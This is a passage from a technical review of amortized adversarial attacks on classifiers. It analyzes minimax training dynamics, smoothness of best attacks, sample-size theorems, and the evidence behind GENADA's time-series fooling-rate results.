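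Jiang and colleagues report a limit cycle on the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ when training starts from $(1,0)$ with step size 0.0001. The path is an exact circle only for infinitely small steps. If both players update simultaneously with step size $\eta$, every step multiplies the distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. The distance grows by only about 0.03% per lap at $\eta = 0.0001$, which would be invisible on a plot, but by 37% per lap at $\eta = 0.1$.

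Haldar and Song's algorithm updates one player after the other, so the update to $y$ uses the new $x$. This keeps $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ constant, so for ordinary step sizes $(x, y)$ stays on an ellipse. Alternating updates prevent the outward spiral but don't converge to the equilibrium.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the cycle to solving the inner problem inexactly. If $y$ is limited to the interval from $-1$ to 1 and always takes its best value, the sign of $x$, small steps bring $x$ close to 0. Another remedy is the extragradient method, in which both players first take a trial step and then update from their original positions, using the gradients at the trial point. In this game, each step of the method multiplies the distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, reducing the distance to a hundredth of its initial value takes 926 steps.

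Bose and colleagues trained their networks with ExtraAdam, which combines this idea with the Adam optimizer. They observe that an equilibrium is a stationary point of gradient training, so training might reach it. In 2020 they called a convergence guarantee for neural networks an open question, because the loss is neither convex in the classifier's weights nor concave in the generator's.

### How the best attack moves

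How well an attack network can keep up depends on how quickly the best attack changes with the classifier. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, study this because it also determines how smooth the classifier's own training problem is. Let $R(w)$ be the worst-case loss at one input for a classifier with weights $w$. If $x'_1$ and $x'_2$ are the best altered inputs for the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, then

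$$\|\nabla R(w_1) - \nabla R(w_2)\|_2 \le C_{ww}\|w_1 - w_2\|_2 + C_{wx}\|x'_1 - x'_2\|_2.$$

The constants $C_{ww}$ and $C_{wx}$ measure how fast the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes with the weights and with the input, respectively. If the best altered input moves at most $C$ times as far as the weights do, the worst-case loss is smooth with constant $C_{ww} + C\,C_{wx}$. If the best altered input jumps, the gradient of the worst-case loss may jump too.

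For a linear two-class classifier, the best change for label 1 has a simple formula under each budget:

$$\delta_2 = -\varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2} \quad \text{(Euclidean)}, \qquad \delta_\infty = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) \quad \text{(max norm)}.$$

The Euclidean attack changes direction gradually as the weights change. Kanai and colleagues prove that it is Lipschitz continuous with constant $\varepsilon/w_{\min}$ as long as the length of $w$ stays above $w_{\min}$. The max-norm attack stays constant until a weight changes sign, and then the corresponding entry jumps by $2\varepsilon$.

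Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the weights change from $(3, -0.01)$ to $(3, 0.01)$. The second entry of the Euclidean attack moves from 0.00033 to $-0.00033$, while that of the max-norm attack jumps from 0.1 to $-0.1$. An attack network that still used the old max-norm value would at first be only slightly weaker, leaving the score 0.002 higher than the best attack does, but this difference would grow with the second weight.

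An attack network can keep up with a classifier that changes gradually. Take the made-up classifier from the beginning, whose weights $(3,-2)$ have length 3.61, with a Euclidean budget of 0.1. If its weights move by 0.01 per round, the best attack moves by at most about 0.00028. Suppose each round of training removes a tenth of the attack network's error. The error then settles at no more than 0.0025, or 2.5% of the budget. If the best attack instead jumped by 0.2, the error would take 42 rounds to return to that level. The assumption of steady progress is strong, since it resembles what the PL condition provides for a fixed classifier.

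Deep networks have no formula for the best attack, and Kanai and colleagues prove only local results. If the best attack lies strictly inside the budget, at a peak where the loss curves downward by at least $\kappa$ in every direction, it moves continuously as the weights change, at most $C_{wx}/\kappa$ times as fast as they do. They prove a similar result for attacks on the edge of a Euclidean budget. Their method doesn't extend to the max norm, which isn't twice differentiable. But an attack at a corner of a max-norm budget stays a local maximum under small changes to the classifier if every entry of the gradient there is nonzero.

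The bound $C_{wx}/\kappa$ also implies a drawback of defenses that flatten the loss around each input, because a flatter peak has a smaller $\kappa$ and its position can shift faster. For the loss $w\delta - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\delta^2$, the peak is at $\delta = w/\kappa$, so reducing $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the best attack move ten times as far for the same change in $w$.

Under any norm, the best attack can also jump from one peak to another. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their analysis. In the regression example, the two norms are identical because there is only one dimension, yet the best attack still jumps from 1 to $-1$ as $c$ passes 0, exactly at the best model. Such jumps often occur at the best model because minimizing a maximum weakens the strongest attack until another is equally strong.

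Near such a tie, an outdated attack can be almost as strong as the best one and still move the model in the wrong direction. If $c$ has just risen to 0.01 and the attacker still uses 1, the loss is 0.98, compared with 1.02 under the best attack. The model's gradient step then increases $c$, while the best attack would make it decrease $c$. A small amortization gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the next training step goes in the right direction.

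Kanai and colleagues propose training the classifier with EntropySGD, which smooths the objective by averaging over nearby weights. They prove that the smoothed objective has a Lipschitz continuous gradient on bounded sets of weights, even if the worst-case loss is not differentiable everywhere. This helps the classifier's optimizer, but the best attack can still change abruptly as the weights change.

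### Hardness in general

The minimax problem includes finding the best attack on a fixed network, which is already hard. Jiang and colleagues add that bilevel problems, in which a leader chooses first and a follower then optimizes its own objective, are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. That result doesn't carry over directly to adversarial training, where the two players have opposite objectives and the attacker's budget is the same for every classifier. If the loss were linear in each player's choice and linear constraints defined the permitted sets, linear programming would solve the problem efficiently.

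*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a theorem closer to the case of two neural networks. It proves that even an approximate local solution is hard to find when the objective is smooth but neither convex for the minimizing player nor concave for the maximizing player. The problem is complete for PPAD, a class that includes finding Nash equilibria in general games, and no one knows an efficient algorithm for PPAD-complete problems. The proof uses constraints that link the two players' choices, which adversarial training doesn't have. The result is also worst-case, so training may still succeed on particular objectives.

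### The 2019 theorem for wide networks

Very wide classifiers avoid part of this difficulty. They are almost linear in their weights near the start of training, so a convex loss such as cross-entropy makes the classifier's side of the problem almost convex. Gao, Cai and colleagues used this in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019).

Let $J_A(w)$ be the classifier's training loss under the attack method $A$ used in training, and let $R(w)$ now be its worst-case loss on the whole training set. Gao and colleagues consider gradient descent that keeps the weights in a region $B$ around their starting values. They prove that if the network is wide enough and training runs long enough with a suitable step size, then with high probability

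$$\min_{t \le T} J_A(w_t) \le \min_{w \in B} R(w) + \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen tolerance and $T$ the number of steps.

The argument comes from online learning, which studies sequences of decisions whose losses change over time. In each round the attacker presents altered data, and the classifier takes a gradient step. For convex losses, the classifier's average loss over all rounds is at most slightly higher than that of any fixed weights on the same altered data. This includes the weights with the lowest worst-case loss in $B$. No attack can raise their loss above that worst case, so the classifier's average loss can't exceed it by much, and in at least one round the classifier's loss is no higher than its average.

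The theorem holds even when the attack is weak, which limits its guarantee. If the attacker changes nothing, $J_A$ is the ordinary training loss, and the theorem guarantees nothing about robustness. The regression example has the same problem. Gradient training settled at $c = -0.1247$, where the loss under the trained attack was 0 but the model's worst-case loss was 1.265, above the lowest possible worst-case loss of 1.

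The amortization gap measures what is missing. The online argument also works if the attack network changes from round to round. If its gap on the training data is at most $g$ in every round, then some round produces a classifier with

$$R(w_t) \le \min_{w \in B} R(w) + \alpha + g.$$

A bound on $g$ would therefore turn the theorem into a guarantee of robustness on the training set. The bound would have to hold for every classifier produced during training, and a convergence theorem for a single frozen classifier doesn't provide such a bound.

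Gao and colleagues also prove that the best worst-case loss in the region is close to zero for sufficiently wide networks of a particular kind. The required width grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. In 2020, *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* by Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues reduced this to a polynomial for two-layer ReLU networks, assuming well-separated training inputs. The over-parameterized network is the classifier, and the bound on its training loss is likewise relative to the attack used.

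## How much data the guarantees require

The finite-data error is the part of the amortization gap that comes from training on a sample. It can arise because the sample is unrepresentative or because the network has memorized it. Haldar and Song's Theorem 4.1 gives a rate at which this error and the approximation error shrink together as the sample grows. However, three of the theorem's assumptions fail in simple examples, and the rates that hold without them are much slower.

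### Attacks that fit the sample too well

In the made-up classifier, suppose the input is always $(0.6, 0.5)$, label 1 has probability 0.7, and the attacker doesn't see the label. The best change against label 1 gives an average loss of 0.738, and the opposite change gives 0.611. An attacker who trains on five examples picks the worse change if at most two of them have label 1, which happens 16% of the time. With 50 examples, the chance of picking the worse change falls to 2.5%.

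A large enough network can also memorize the label of every training input. Suppose the inputs all differ slightly but lie close to $(0.6, 0.5)$, and each label is equally likely. The network can then choose the change that most increases the loss for each memorized label. Its average training loss is 0.985, the same as for an attacker who sees the labels. The memorized labels don't help on new inputs. If the network makes each change half the time on those inputs, its average loss is 0.735, which is worse for the attacker than the 0.771 from always making the better of the two changes.

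Testing on fresh inputs reveals this problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, the success rate on 1,000 fresh inputs lies within 4.3 percentage points of the true success rate with 95% probability, whatever the size of the network. But the test doesn't show how much stronger the best attack would be, so bounding the amortization gap still requires a theorem.

### What Theorem 4.1 states

Haldar and Song fit both a classifier and an attack network to $n$ examples. Here $\ell(f,a)$ is the loss of classifier $f$ under attack $a$, $a^f$ is the best attack on $f$, and $f^*$ is the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most a fixed multiple of".

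The classifiers have Hölder smoothness $\omega_f$. The attacks respect the budget and have piecewise Hölder smoothness $\omega$. Both classes must be compact when the distance between two functions is their largest difference, written $\|\cdot\|$. The theorem has four further assumptions, unrelated to GENADA's A1 to A3:

- A0: The best classifier $f^*$ belongs to its class, on a set of inputs with Minkowski dimension $d_f$. For every $f$, the best attack $a^f$ belongs to the class of attacks, on data with dimension $d$.
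- A1: The loss is Lipschitz continuous in both functions, so $\ell(f,a) - \ell(f',a') \lesssim \|f-f'\| + \|a-a'\|$.
- A2: For every set $S$ of inputs, with $\|\cdot\|_S$ the largest difference on $S$,

$$\mathbb{V}\big[\ell(f,a^f) - \ell(f^*,a^{f^*})\big] \lesssim \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f,a^f) - \ell(f^*,a^{f^*})\big] \lesssim \|f-f^*\|_S^2.$$

- A3: For every set $S$ of inputs,

$$\mathbb{V}\big[\ell(f,a^f) - \ell(f,a)\big] \lesssim \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f,a^f) - \ell(f,a)\big] \lesssim \|a^f-a\|_S^2 + P(x \notin S)^{2\omega}.$$

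Here $\mathbb{V}$ is the variance. Now choose a number $r$ that is at least as large as both $d/\omega$ and $d_f/\omega_f$, and a slightly larger number $\bar r$. Both networks have fixed depth, while their width and number of nonzero weights grow as $n^{r/(r+2)}$. The largest weight may grow as a power of $n$. If the fitted classifier $\hat f$ and the fitted attacks $\hat a^f$ are close enough to optimal on the sample, then

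$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f,a^{\hat f}) - \ell(f^*,a^{f^*})\big] = o_P\big(n^{-2/(2+\bar r)}\big),$$

$$\sup_f\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f,a^f) - \ell(f,\hat a^f)\big] = o_P\big(n^{-2/(2+\bar r)}\big).$$

The second line bounds the amortization gap for all classifier networks of the given size at once. The symbol $o_P$ means that the left side, divided by the expression in parentheses, goes to zero in probability. Since $\bar r$ can be arbitrarily close to $r$, the rate is about $n^{-2/(2+r)}$. When $r = d/\omega$, this is the classical optimal rate for estimating a function from noisy measurements under squared error.

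### The proof's route through *Adversarial Estimators*

The proof relies on a general theory by Metzger (2022), in *Adversarial Estimators*. It covers estimates that come from minimizing an objective over some parameters while maximizing it over others, as in generative adversarial networks and several methods from econometrics. For the attack network, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An attack whose true average shortfall is $\Delta$ can look as good as the best one only if chance variation in the sample makes up the difference. That variation is about $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $V$ is the variance of the shortfall. If $V \lesssim \Delta$, as A3 assumes, then $\Delta$ can be at most about $1/n$. Without this condition it could be about $1/\sqrt n$.
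2. A network with $W$ nonzero weights can compute many different attacks, any of which might look good by chance. This raises the error to about $W/n$, up to logarithmic factors. With $W = n^{r/(r+2)}$, it is $n^{-2/(r+2)}$.
3. By the approximation theorem, some network of this size is within about $W^{-\omega/d}$ of the best attack, except on a set with probability about $W^{-1/d}$. A3 turns each of these into a loss of about $W^{-2\omega/d}$, which is at most $n^{-2/(r+2)}$ because $r \ge d/\omega$.
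4. Any shortfall in optimizing on the sample is added to the total.

Metzger's version of A3 uses the first power of the excluded set's probability. This is harmless there because the target functions have no jumps and the excluded set is empty or has negligible probability. Haldar and Song allow jumps and raise the probability to the power $2\omega$, which is exactly the power at which the jumps stop slowing the rate. They do not derive this exponent.

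Metzger also proves that an approximate equilibrium on the sample solves the nested minimax problem there, to within the sum of the two players' tolerances. The lemma works in only one direction, although Haldar and Song treat finding an equilibrium and solving the minimax problem as equivalent. The one-input regression game also has no pure equilibrium to which the lemma could apply.

### What the rate means for sample size

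Halving $n^{-2/(2+r)}$ takes $2^{(2+r)/2}$ times as much data, and the network must grow too.

| $r$ | Data for half the bound | Weights for half the bound | Data for a tenth of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times | 100 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 32 times | 1 million times |
| 30 | 65,536 times | 32,768 times | $10^{16}$ times |

At $r = 10$, halving the bound would require increasing GENADA's largest dataset from 613 training series to about 39,000. For handwritten digits, the published dimension estimates range from 13.1 to 37, so halving the bound would require between about 190 and 740,000 times as much data if $\omega = 1$. The actual gap may shrink faster, since the theorem only gives an upper bound.

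These figures assume that the data's low dimension keeps $r$ small. That can be true for an attack on a frozen classifier, but not when the classifier is learned too. The classifier's worst-case loss depends on its values at every permitted altered input, and these inputs fill a small ball around each data point. They therefore have the full dimension of the input space, so $d_f = D$. With 784 pixels and $\omega_f = 2$, $r$ is at least 392, and halving the bound takes about $2 \times 10^{59}$ times as much data.

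Metzger offers a possible way around this that Haldar and Song don't use. The theory also covers functions built from simpler ones that each depend on only a few inputs. The dimension in the rate is then the number of inputs each simpler function uses, even if the data fill the whole space.

The network size in the theorem also depends on $r$, which is unknown for real data. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) addresses a similar problem with an estimator that adapts to the data.

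### Fitted networks that training may not find

Theorem 4.1 assumes that the fitted networks are nearly globally optimal on the sample. For every classifier, the attack network must come within $o_P(n^{-2/(2+\bar r)})$ of the highest average loss that any network of its size can reach. The theorem provides no method for finding such a network, so it gives no guarantee for gradient training.

In the three-class linear example, small gradient steps lead the attack network to a suboptimal local maximum. If every training input is 0, the shortfall stays at 0.415 no matter how many examples there are.

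For large enough $n$, it is also impossible for a network to meet the requirements of both Theorem 4.1 and the known training guarantees. The PL condition from the tangent kernel requires at least as many weights as there are output values in the training set, and that number grows in proportion to $n$. Theorem 4.1 lets the number of nonzero weights grow only as $n^{r/(r+2)}$. For GENADA's largest dataset, the PL condition requires at least 144,055 weights, whereas $613^{5/6}$ is about 210, although the theorem allows any constant factor in front of the 210.

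### Testing the assumptions

Compactness fails for attacks with jumps. For example, attacks on a single input might switch from $-0.2$ to $0.2$ at different points. Any two of them differ by 0.4 between their switching points, so no sequence of distinct ones can converge. The rate can still hold without compactness, because the proof relies on counting networks, but the same limit on the pieces' complexity must apply to all classifiers.

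A2 fails as printed because $S$ could be a single point, and any classifier that agreed with $f^*$ there would then have to be as good as $f^*$ everywhere. Metzger's version avoids this problem by adding the probability of the excluded inputs.

Even when $S$ contains every permitted input, the square in A2 can be wrong. Suppose the input is always 0.5, the correct answer is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, the loss is the squared error, and the budget is 0.1. The best model always predicts 0 and has a worst-case loss of 1. For small positive $u$, the model $10u(x - 0.5)$ differs from the best model by at most $u$ on the permitted inputs, and the attacker can always push its prediction away from the correct answer by $u$. Its worst-case loss is therefore $(1+u)^2$. This exceeds the minimum by $2u + u^2$, which no fixed multiple of $u^2$ can bound as $u$ approaches 0.

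The variance part of A3 holds whenever the loss lies between 0 and $B$. At every input, the best attack is at least as strong as any other, so the shortfall $s$ also lies between 0 and $B$. Therefore $\mathbb{V}[s] \le \mathbb{E}[s^2] \le B\,\mathbb{E}[s]$.

The other half of A3 fails in the made-up classifier, where the best change is at a corner of the budget. A small error of $\eta$ there lowers the loss roughly in proportion to $\eta$, so no fixed multiple of $\eta^2$ can bound the drop. Metzger justifies the square with a Taylor expansion, which works where the slope at the optimum is zero, but not at such a corner.

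For the excluded set, suppose all inputs have label 1 and a score of 0.3. Suppose also that the network makes the best change to all inputs except a share $p$, where it makes the opposite change. The average loss then falls by $0.427p$. With $\omega = 2$, A3 limits this fall to a fixed multiple of $p^4$. That multiple would have to be at least 427,000 for $p = 0.01$ and 427 million for $p = 0.001$.

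The shortfall can scale with a higher power of $p$ if the network merely puts a jump in the wrong place. In the parabola example with $x$ uniform on $[-1,1]$, an attack that switches sign slightly too late falls short of the best attack by $0.8p^2$, because the two changes are almost equally good near the jump. But the approximation theorem doesn't restrict what the network does on the excluded set, so it can't guarantee this smaller shortfall.

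### Corrected rates

If the loss is Lipschitz continuous and bounded, the earlier bound $K\eta + Bp$ can safely replace the second half of A3. For example, if $d = 20$ and $\omega = 2$, then $r = 10$ and the network has about $n^{5/6}$ weights. The attack error then contributes a term of order $n^{-1/12}$ and the excluded set contributes one of order $n^{-1/24}$, instead of $n^{-1/6}$ for both.

A larger network does slightly better. Because the variance condition still holds, the finite-data error is about $W/n$. Choosing $W$ so that this error matches the approximation error gives a rate of $n^{-1/(1+r)}$ without jumps and $n^{-1/(1+d)}$ with jumps.

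| Bound for $d = 20$, $\omega = 2$ | Rate | Data for half the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 4.1 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| Corrected, no jumps, same network size | $n^{-1/12}$ | 4,096 times |
| Corrected, with jumps, same network size | $n^{-1/24}$ | 17 million times |
| Corrected, no jumps, larger network | $n^{-1/11}$ | 2,048 times |
| Corrected, with jumps, larger network | $n^{-1/21}$ | 2.1 million times |

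These corrected rates are unpublished calculations for a frozen classifier, and they ignore logarithmic factors. They still hold only if training gets close to a global optimum and, where the attack is discontinuous, if the amount of data near the discontinuities is limited.

### Bounds on transfer between classifiers

An attacker without access to the target needs changes that work on classifiers it hasn't seen. Wang and Farnia (2022), in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, score an attack by its average loss against the classifier that copes with it best:

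$$T(a) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(x+a(x,y)),y\big).$$

Every classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ then has an average loss of at least $T(a)$ under the attack. The attacker can estimate only the corresponding sample score, $\hat T(a)$. Wang and Farnia prove a bound on $\hat T(a) - T(a)$, which limits how much the sample score can overstate the attack's strength.

Their attacks come from a substitute classifier $h$ and have a penalty on the size of the change instead of a budget. The attack maximizes the average of $\ell(h(x+a(x,y)),y) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|a(x,y)\|_2^2$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all substitutes that meet the conditions satisfy

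$$\hat T(a) - T(a) \le O\left(c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{(b + L_h/\lambda)(R_{\mathcal{F}} + L_h R_h/\tau^2)\ln n \,\ln H}{n}\right).$$

Here $c$ bounds the loss, $b$ bounds the norm of the matrix of all $n$ inputs, and $H$ bounds the width of the layers. $L_h$ is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the substitute's layers, and $R_{\mathcal{F}}$ and $R_h$ grow with the weights of the targets and the substitute. The constant $\tau$ is a safety margin in the condition on $\lambda$. Each new input adds a row to the matrix, so $b$ normally grows like $\sqrt n$. This slows the second term, which would fall almost as fast as $1/n$ if $b$ were fixed. Both terms fall roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the bound takes about four times the data.

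The condition on $\lambda$ restricts the theorem to very small changes to the input. The penalty must outweigh the curvature of the substitute's loss, as estimated from the norms of its layers. If the substitute has ten layers with spectral norm 1 and suitable activation functions, the change must have a Euclidean length below 0.1. With spectral norm 2, the length must be below 0.0005. In their 2022 experiments, Wang and Farnia allowed changes of up to 5% of the average length of an image. For a small color image with all 3,072 values at 0.5, 5% of the length is 1.4.

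The bound suggests using substitutes with small layer norms, and the experiments support this. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Farnia computed PGD attacks on an AlexNet substitute and used them against VGG-16. Capping the substitute's layer norms at 1 raised VGG-16's error rate from 10.5% to 16.2% and reduced the gap between the substitute's training and test accuracy from 54.5 to 34.2 percentage points. However, that gap is not $\hat T(a) - T(a)$, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly. The theorem also covers only attacks computed from a substitute. A bound for a trained attack network would need a term for that network's weights.

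*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) treats the substitute classifiers as the sample. Its complexity bound is tighter when there are more substitutes and when they are simpler. An attacker who wants attacks to transfer therefore has two sample sizes to consider, the number of inputs and the number of classifiers.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) proves that, for tasks that small enough circuits can learn with an error below 1/25, a transferable attack, a defense, or both exist for at least half of all problem sizes in the long run. The theorem doesn't establish which.

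### Recent bounds for adversarial training

Most recent sample-size results concern the classifier. *S2O* (2026) uses an earlier bound for ReLU classifiers with $q$ layers of $h$ units. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the error rate under the worst attack on new inputs exceeds the share of training inputs that the worst attack can bring within a margin $\gamma$ of an error by at most

$$O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(b+\varepsilon)^2 q^2 h \ln(qh)\,\Phi + \ln(qn/\alpha)}{\gamma^2 n}}\right), \qquad \Phi = \prod_{i=1}^q \|W_i\|_2^2 \,\sum_{i=1}^q \frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2},$$

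where $b$ now bounds the length of a single input, $\|W_i\|_2$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, and $\|W_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Take ten layers of 256 units, $b + \varepsilon = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$. Even if every spectral norm is 1, the expression under the root falls below 1 only after about 200 million examples, ignoring the hidden constant. With spectral norms of 2, it takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for smaller samples. A classifier trained against an attack network has a further problem, because the measured training error may understate the error under the worst attack.

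For some models, attacks do not make learning much harder. *Concave Certificates* (2026) compares the complexity of a class of losses with and without attacks. One measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well a class can fit random signs. For linear models, attacks increase it by at most an amount proportional to the attack budget and the bound on the weights. Under another measure in the paper, attacks add no complexity because they only shift the losses.

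*Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) studies networks that reconstruct signals and derives bounds for FGSM attacks of limited Euclidean length. The attack it analyzes is closer to an attack network than most, because it is a specific function of the input rather than the worst case over all allowed perturbations. But a guarantee against FGSM doesn't extend to stronger attacks.

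*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) avoids the exponential dependence on dimension by counting training points that meet certain conditions. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the risk under attack from a count of $k$ out of $n$. The bounds approach $k/n$ at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln n}/\sqrt n$ for all $k$ at once, or $1/n$ for a fixed $k$. Like a test on fresh inputs, the bounds assess one fitted model and don't measure how far that model is from the best possible one.

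Stability analysis measures how much the trained model would change if one training example were different. It follows the steps of the training algorithm, so it doesn't have to assume that training reaches a near-global optimum. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, apply it to several learners that train on separate data and share their weights with their neighbors. Their bound on the difference between training and test performance grows with the perturbation budget and the number of training steps. They assume convex losses, so the result covers logistic regression but not deep classifiers or the training of attack networks.

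## What experiments show about trained attack networks

Trained attack networks often come close to attacks that compute gradients for each input, and sometimes do better. In the GENADA tests of August 2026, attack networks changed 71% of the classifiers' predictions on average, compared with 80% for a ten-step gradient attack. None of the studies described here computed the pointwise best attack, so they didn't measure the amortization gap. Several also compared their networks with needlessly weak gradient attacks.

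### GENADA's fooling rates

Baronov and colleagues used three public two-class time-series datasets. PowerCons has 180 training and 180 test series of 144 values, GunPoint has 50 training and 150 test series of 150 values, and Strawberry has 613 training and 370 test series of 235 values. On each dataset they trained three classifiers: LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the series one value at a time; ResCNN, a convolutional network; and PatchTST, a transformer that processes the series in short segments. Each attack network used one of these three designs, a recurrent network with attention (RNNA), or a state-space model (S4).

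The perturbation budget was between 0.3 and 0.4 in the max norm on normalized data. The baselines were FGSM and its ten-step iterative version, iFGSM. Iterative GENADA applies the attack network up to 20 times in a row and uses an equal part of the budget each time. The fooling rate is the share of test series whose predicted class changes.

| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | iFGSM | GENADA, one pass | GENADA, iterative |
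|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 0.361 | 0.113 | 0.185 | 0.674 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 0.382 | 0.674 | 0.661 | 0.572 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 0.382 | 0.887 | 0.456 | 0.744 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 0.533 | 0.820 | 0.713 | 0.773 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 0.876 | 0.969 | 0.773 | 0.907 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 0.064 | 0.989 | 0.873 | 0.773 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 0.824 | 0.873 | 0.789 | 0.757 |
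| Strawberry | PatchTST | 0.629 | 0.893 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 0.227 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.530 |

The one-pass network beat FGSM in six of the nine cases and iFGSM in three. It trailed iFGSM most on PowerCons with ResCNN, where it fooled the classifier on 45.6% of the series and iFGSM did so on 88.7%. It beat iFGSM most clearly on Strawberry with PatchTST, by 95.1% to 89.3%, a difference of about 21 series. On Strawberry with ResCNN, the difference was only one or two series.

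The network's remaining win over iFGSM, 0.185 against 0.113 on PowerCons with LSTM, is weak evidence of the network's strength because iFGSM failed there. One step of FGSM reached 0.361 with the same kind of budget, and iterative GENADA reached 0.674. Ten small steps can do worse than one large step if they climb to a nearby local maximum that the large step passes over.

If all four attacks used the same budget and test series, the best possible attack would do at least as well as the highest rate in each row. These highest rates average 87%, so one-pass GENADA would be at least 16 percentage points below the best possible attack on average, although it was only 9 points below iFGSM.

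### How the table can mislead

The GENADA columns show the best result among all the attack networks tried, which favors GENADA if the best network was chosen using the same test series. Suppose five attack networks each have a true fooling rate of 70% and are tested on 150 series. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and the highest of the five would average about 74% if the rates were independent.

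The baseline figures may also come from a different kind of evaluation. A fooling rate on 180 series must be a multiple of 1/180. The table reports a rate of 0.113, but 20 changed predictions would give 0.111 and 21 would give 0.117. Seven of the nine iFGSM rates fail to match a multiple of 1/180, compared with one of the nine for one-pass GENADA. Averaging over several runs would explain the mismatches, but the table would then compare average results for iFGSM with the best results for GENADA.

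The fooling rate can put iFGSM at a disadvantage. In Baronov and colleagues' formula, iFGSM raises the loss on the label $y$. If $y$ is the true label and the classifier already gets a series wrong, a higher loss makes it more confident in the wrong class, so the prediction doesn't change. With two classes, the fooling rate of an attack that always raises the loss can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on unaltered series. GENADA's network doesn't take the label as input, so it may push a misclassified series back toward the correct class. If the prediction then becomes correct, the fooling rate still counts it as a success.

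If PatchTST classified about 90% of the unaltered Strawberry series correctly, this effect alone could explain why GENADA beat iFGSM there. The table doesn't give the classifiers' accuracy, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Counting errors instead of changed predictions would avoid the problem.

### What the results say about GENADA's theorem

GENADA's convergence theorem bounds the average loss of the tanh network, but the table counts changed predictions under the sign version, so it can't confirm the theorem. Baronov and colleagues also give no values for the theorem's constants. The table does give some indication of where the errors come from.

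On Strawberry with ResCNN, the fooling rate dropped from 0.973 with the one-pass attack to 0.530 with the iterative one. A flexible enough network could reproduce the one-pass attack by outputting the same signs at every step, so the best iterative attack is at least as strong as the best one-pass attack. The drop therefore probably comes from training. To save memory, Baronov and colleagues passed gradients back through only the last three steps.

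Results also depended on the attack network's architecture, in ways that universal approximation theorems don't predict. PatchTST was the most reliable, S4 did best among the networks trained by imitation on larger datasets, and LSTM and ResCNN were consistently the weakest.

### What the speed costs

Once trained, GENADA's networks were the fastest attacks, but training them needs a backward pass through the classifier for every series in every epoch. On the Strawberry dataset, training for the maximum of 200 epochs takes 122,600 backward passes. iFGSM uses ten passes per series, so it could attack 12,260 series with the same number of passes, 33 times the number in the test set. Training a network is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker has many series to attack or needs each attack very quickly.

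An attack network trained against the LSTM needs the LSTM's gradients, even if the attack network is built like PatchTST. Baronov and colleagues nonetheless argue that the method suits black-box settings, because it works even when the attack network and the classifier have different designs. A real test of this claim would be to train the attack network against one classifier and then use it to attack another whose gradients it had never used.

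### Students that beat their teacher

GENADA's distilled variant comes closer to the black-box setting. It trains a student network to copy stored attacks generated by a teacher, iFGSM. On the Strawberry dataset, computing the stored attacks takes 6,130 backward passes through the classifier, a twentieth of the number needed for 200 epochs of direct training.

The students did best on Strawberry, the largest dataset, where the strongest nearly matched the teacher. On GunPoint, with only 50 training series, the best students kept most of the teacher's fooling rate, but weaker designs lost much of it. This is consistent with error from limited training data, but the datasets differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly that error shrinks as data grows.

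Baronov and colleagues report that S4 students fooled two of the three Strawberry classifiers more often than the teacher did, although their paper calls the teacher's fooling rate a hard upper bound for the student. The bound holds only for a student that copies the teacher perfectly, because an imperfect copy can leave out some of the teacher's mistakes.

The three-class linear classifier discussed earlier shows how this can happen. It misclassifies inputs $t$ above 1.2 or below $-0.833$, and the budget is 1. Suppose 95% of the inputs are at $-0.1$ and 5% are at 0. The teacher succeeds on the inputs at $-0.1$ by moving them left to $-1.1$. It fails on the inputs at 0 because it follows the gradient and moves them to the right, only as far as 1. Its success rate is therefore 95%.

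Now suppose the student is too simple to tell the two inputs apart. The single change that minimizes its squared error is the average of the teacher's changes, $0.95 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times 1 = -0.9$. This moves the inputs to $-1.0$ and $-0.9$, and the classifier gets both wrong. The student's success rate is 100%, although its average loss is 1.007, lower than the teacher's 1.172.

The student can exceed the teacher in loss as well if it trains with a smaller budget than it uses to attack, which GENADA's design allows. With a training budget of 0.5, the student learns to output nearly $-0.5$ for both inputs. Scaling this output up to the full budget gives a change of nearly $-1$ and an average loss of about 1.192.

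A student doesn't see the label, so the way the fooling rate treats already misclassified series could also give it a higher rate than its teacher. Without a count of those misclassified series, one can't tell which effect helped the S4 students.

### Two-dimensional tests from 2023

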